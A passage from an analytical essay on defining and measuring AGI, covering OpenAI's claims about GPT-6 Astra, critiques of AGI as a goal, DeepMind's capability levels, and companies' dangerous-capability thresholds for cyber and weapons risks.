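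Brockman also called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, takes this to mean that AGI has become a marketing term. The timing partly supports that view, since Brockman welcomed the "AGI era" 129 days after the contract changed. In March, a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to the expert panel and affected both companies' income. By September, a claim to have reached AGI no longer affected either company's income, and nobody had to check it.

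Tech Trenches also points out that OpenAI's launch materials didn't include a result on GDPval, the company's own test of economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations. Of OpenAI's tests, GDPval is the closest to the charter's definition of AGI, so the result would have been more relevant than another mathematics score. A high score still would not have proved that Astra was an AGI, because the test doesn't cover whole jobs that last for months.

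A company's financial interest doesn't make its claims false, however. Companies know their own systems best, and they don't always overrate them. DeepMind's researchers, for example, placed Google's Bard at Level 1, the same level as its competitors. As a reasonable compromise, companies could propose definitions and run tests while someone else certifies the results, as the 2025 panel was supposed to do.

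### AGI as a target

Some critics think that a better definition of AGI would not help because AGI is the wrong goal. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers should stop treating it as the "north star" of their field, partly because the term makes people seem to agree when they want different things. A hospital might want a system that never misses a tumor, while a film studio might want one that surprises its writers. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* describes a strong version of this view, in which disagreements about AGI are conflicts over which abilities and futures are worth pursuing, so more test results wouldn't resolve them.

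This is a good argument against expecting everyone to accept one scale, but a weaker one against having any scale. People with different values can still want to know how widely useful a system is, and would only need to choose their own tasks. Much AI safety research, such as work on detecting deceptive models, also doesn't depend on deciding which systems are AGI.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AGI is not a milestone, because businesses would still need a long time to reorganize their work before it transformed the economy. Microsoft and OpenAI's decision to remove AGI from their payment terms fits this view, since it suggests they could plan their business without such a milestone.

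Morris and colleagues give a reason to think some effects could still be sudden. They suggest that a system with very uneven abilities will mostly help workers, who can do the parts it does badly. A system with more even abilities might have little effect on jobs until it becomes cheaper than people, and then replace many of them quickly. This is a hypothesis, and the timing would depend on price as well as ability. But if it is right, a system's general level matters more than Narayanan and Kapoor's argument implies.

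Using several levels instead of a single AGI threshold avoids giving one point too much importance, but each level still needs a justification. Nobody has shown that reaching the 50th percentile of skilled adults has any particular effect that reaching the 45th doesn't.

### Thresholds for dangerous abilities

The main alternative to a general level is a threshold for one dangerous ability, and AI companies already use such thresholds to make safety decisions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two for cyberattacks, High and Critical. In the 2025 version, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Models at either level need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. Anthropic has one threshold for help with known types of chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and another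 for help with novel ones (CB-2).

OpenAI announced on September 1, 2026, that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, and said it would give only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber abilities. On the DeepMind grid, the same model is only at Level 1 ("Emerging") out of 5 if "most" tasks means a very high percentage of them. Both ratings could be correct, but a Level 1 rating would give nobody a reason to restrict access, while OpenAI can use the Critical rating to decide which ability to restrict and how urgently.

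It can be sensible for a company to act on a safety threshold when there is only a small chance that a model has crossed it, but a small chance that a system is an AGI would be a very poor reason to announce one. In August, OpenAI said that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and it paused internal work on it that didn't meet stricter controls. If missing a dangerous model would do 100 times as much harm as applying unnecessary safeguards, the safeguards are worth applying whenever the chance of danger is above about 1%.

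These thresholds have some of the same problems as general levels. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. That judgment depends on how much help is too much and which weapons count as novel, just as placement on the DeepMind grid depends on the meaning of "most".

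The companies also judge their own models. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, OpenAI's leaders make the final decision with advice from an internal safety group. Anthropic hopes to have independent reviews but still certifies its own results.

A list of thresholds can also miss dangers that nobody thought to include. Morris and colleagues note that a complex attack usually combines reasoning, programming and specialist knowledge. They therefore suggest tracking a system's general floor as well, because a rising floor may be an early sign of dangerous abilities. This would be a good use for a general level, but someone still needs to test whether the floor predicts those abilities.

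Proposals to limit superintelligence might also need a general measure. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, November 30, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI companies to agree on such limits, with safeguards before each step up. The companies would first have to agree on what counts as a step above human level, where percentiles no longer distinguish systems. They could define each step by a specific ability, such as running a large AI research project without supervision, but then they would be using capability thresholds again rather than a general measure.
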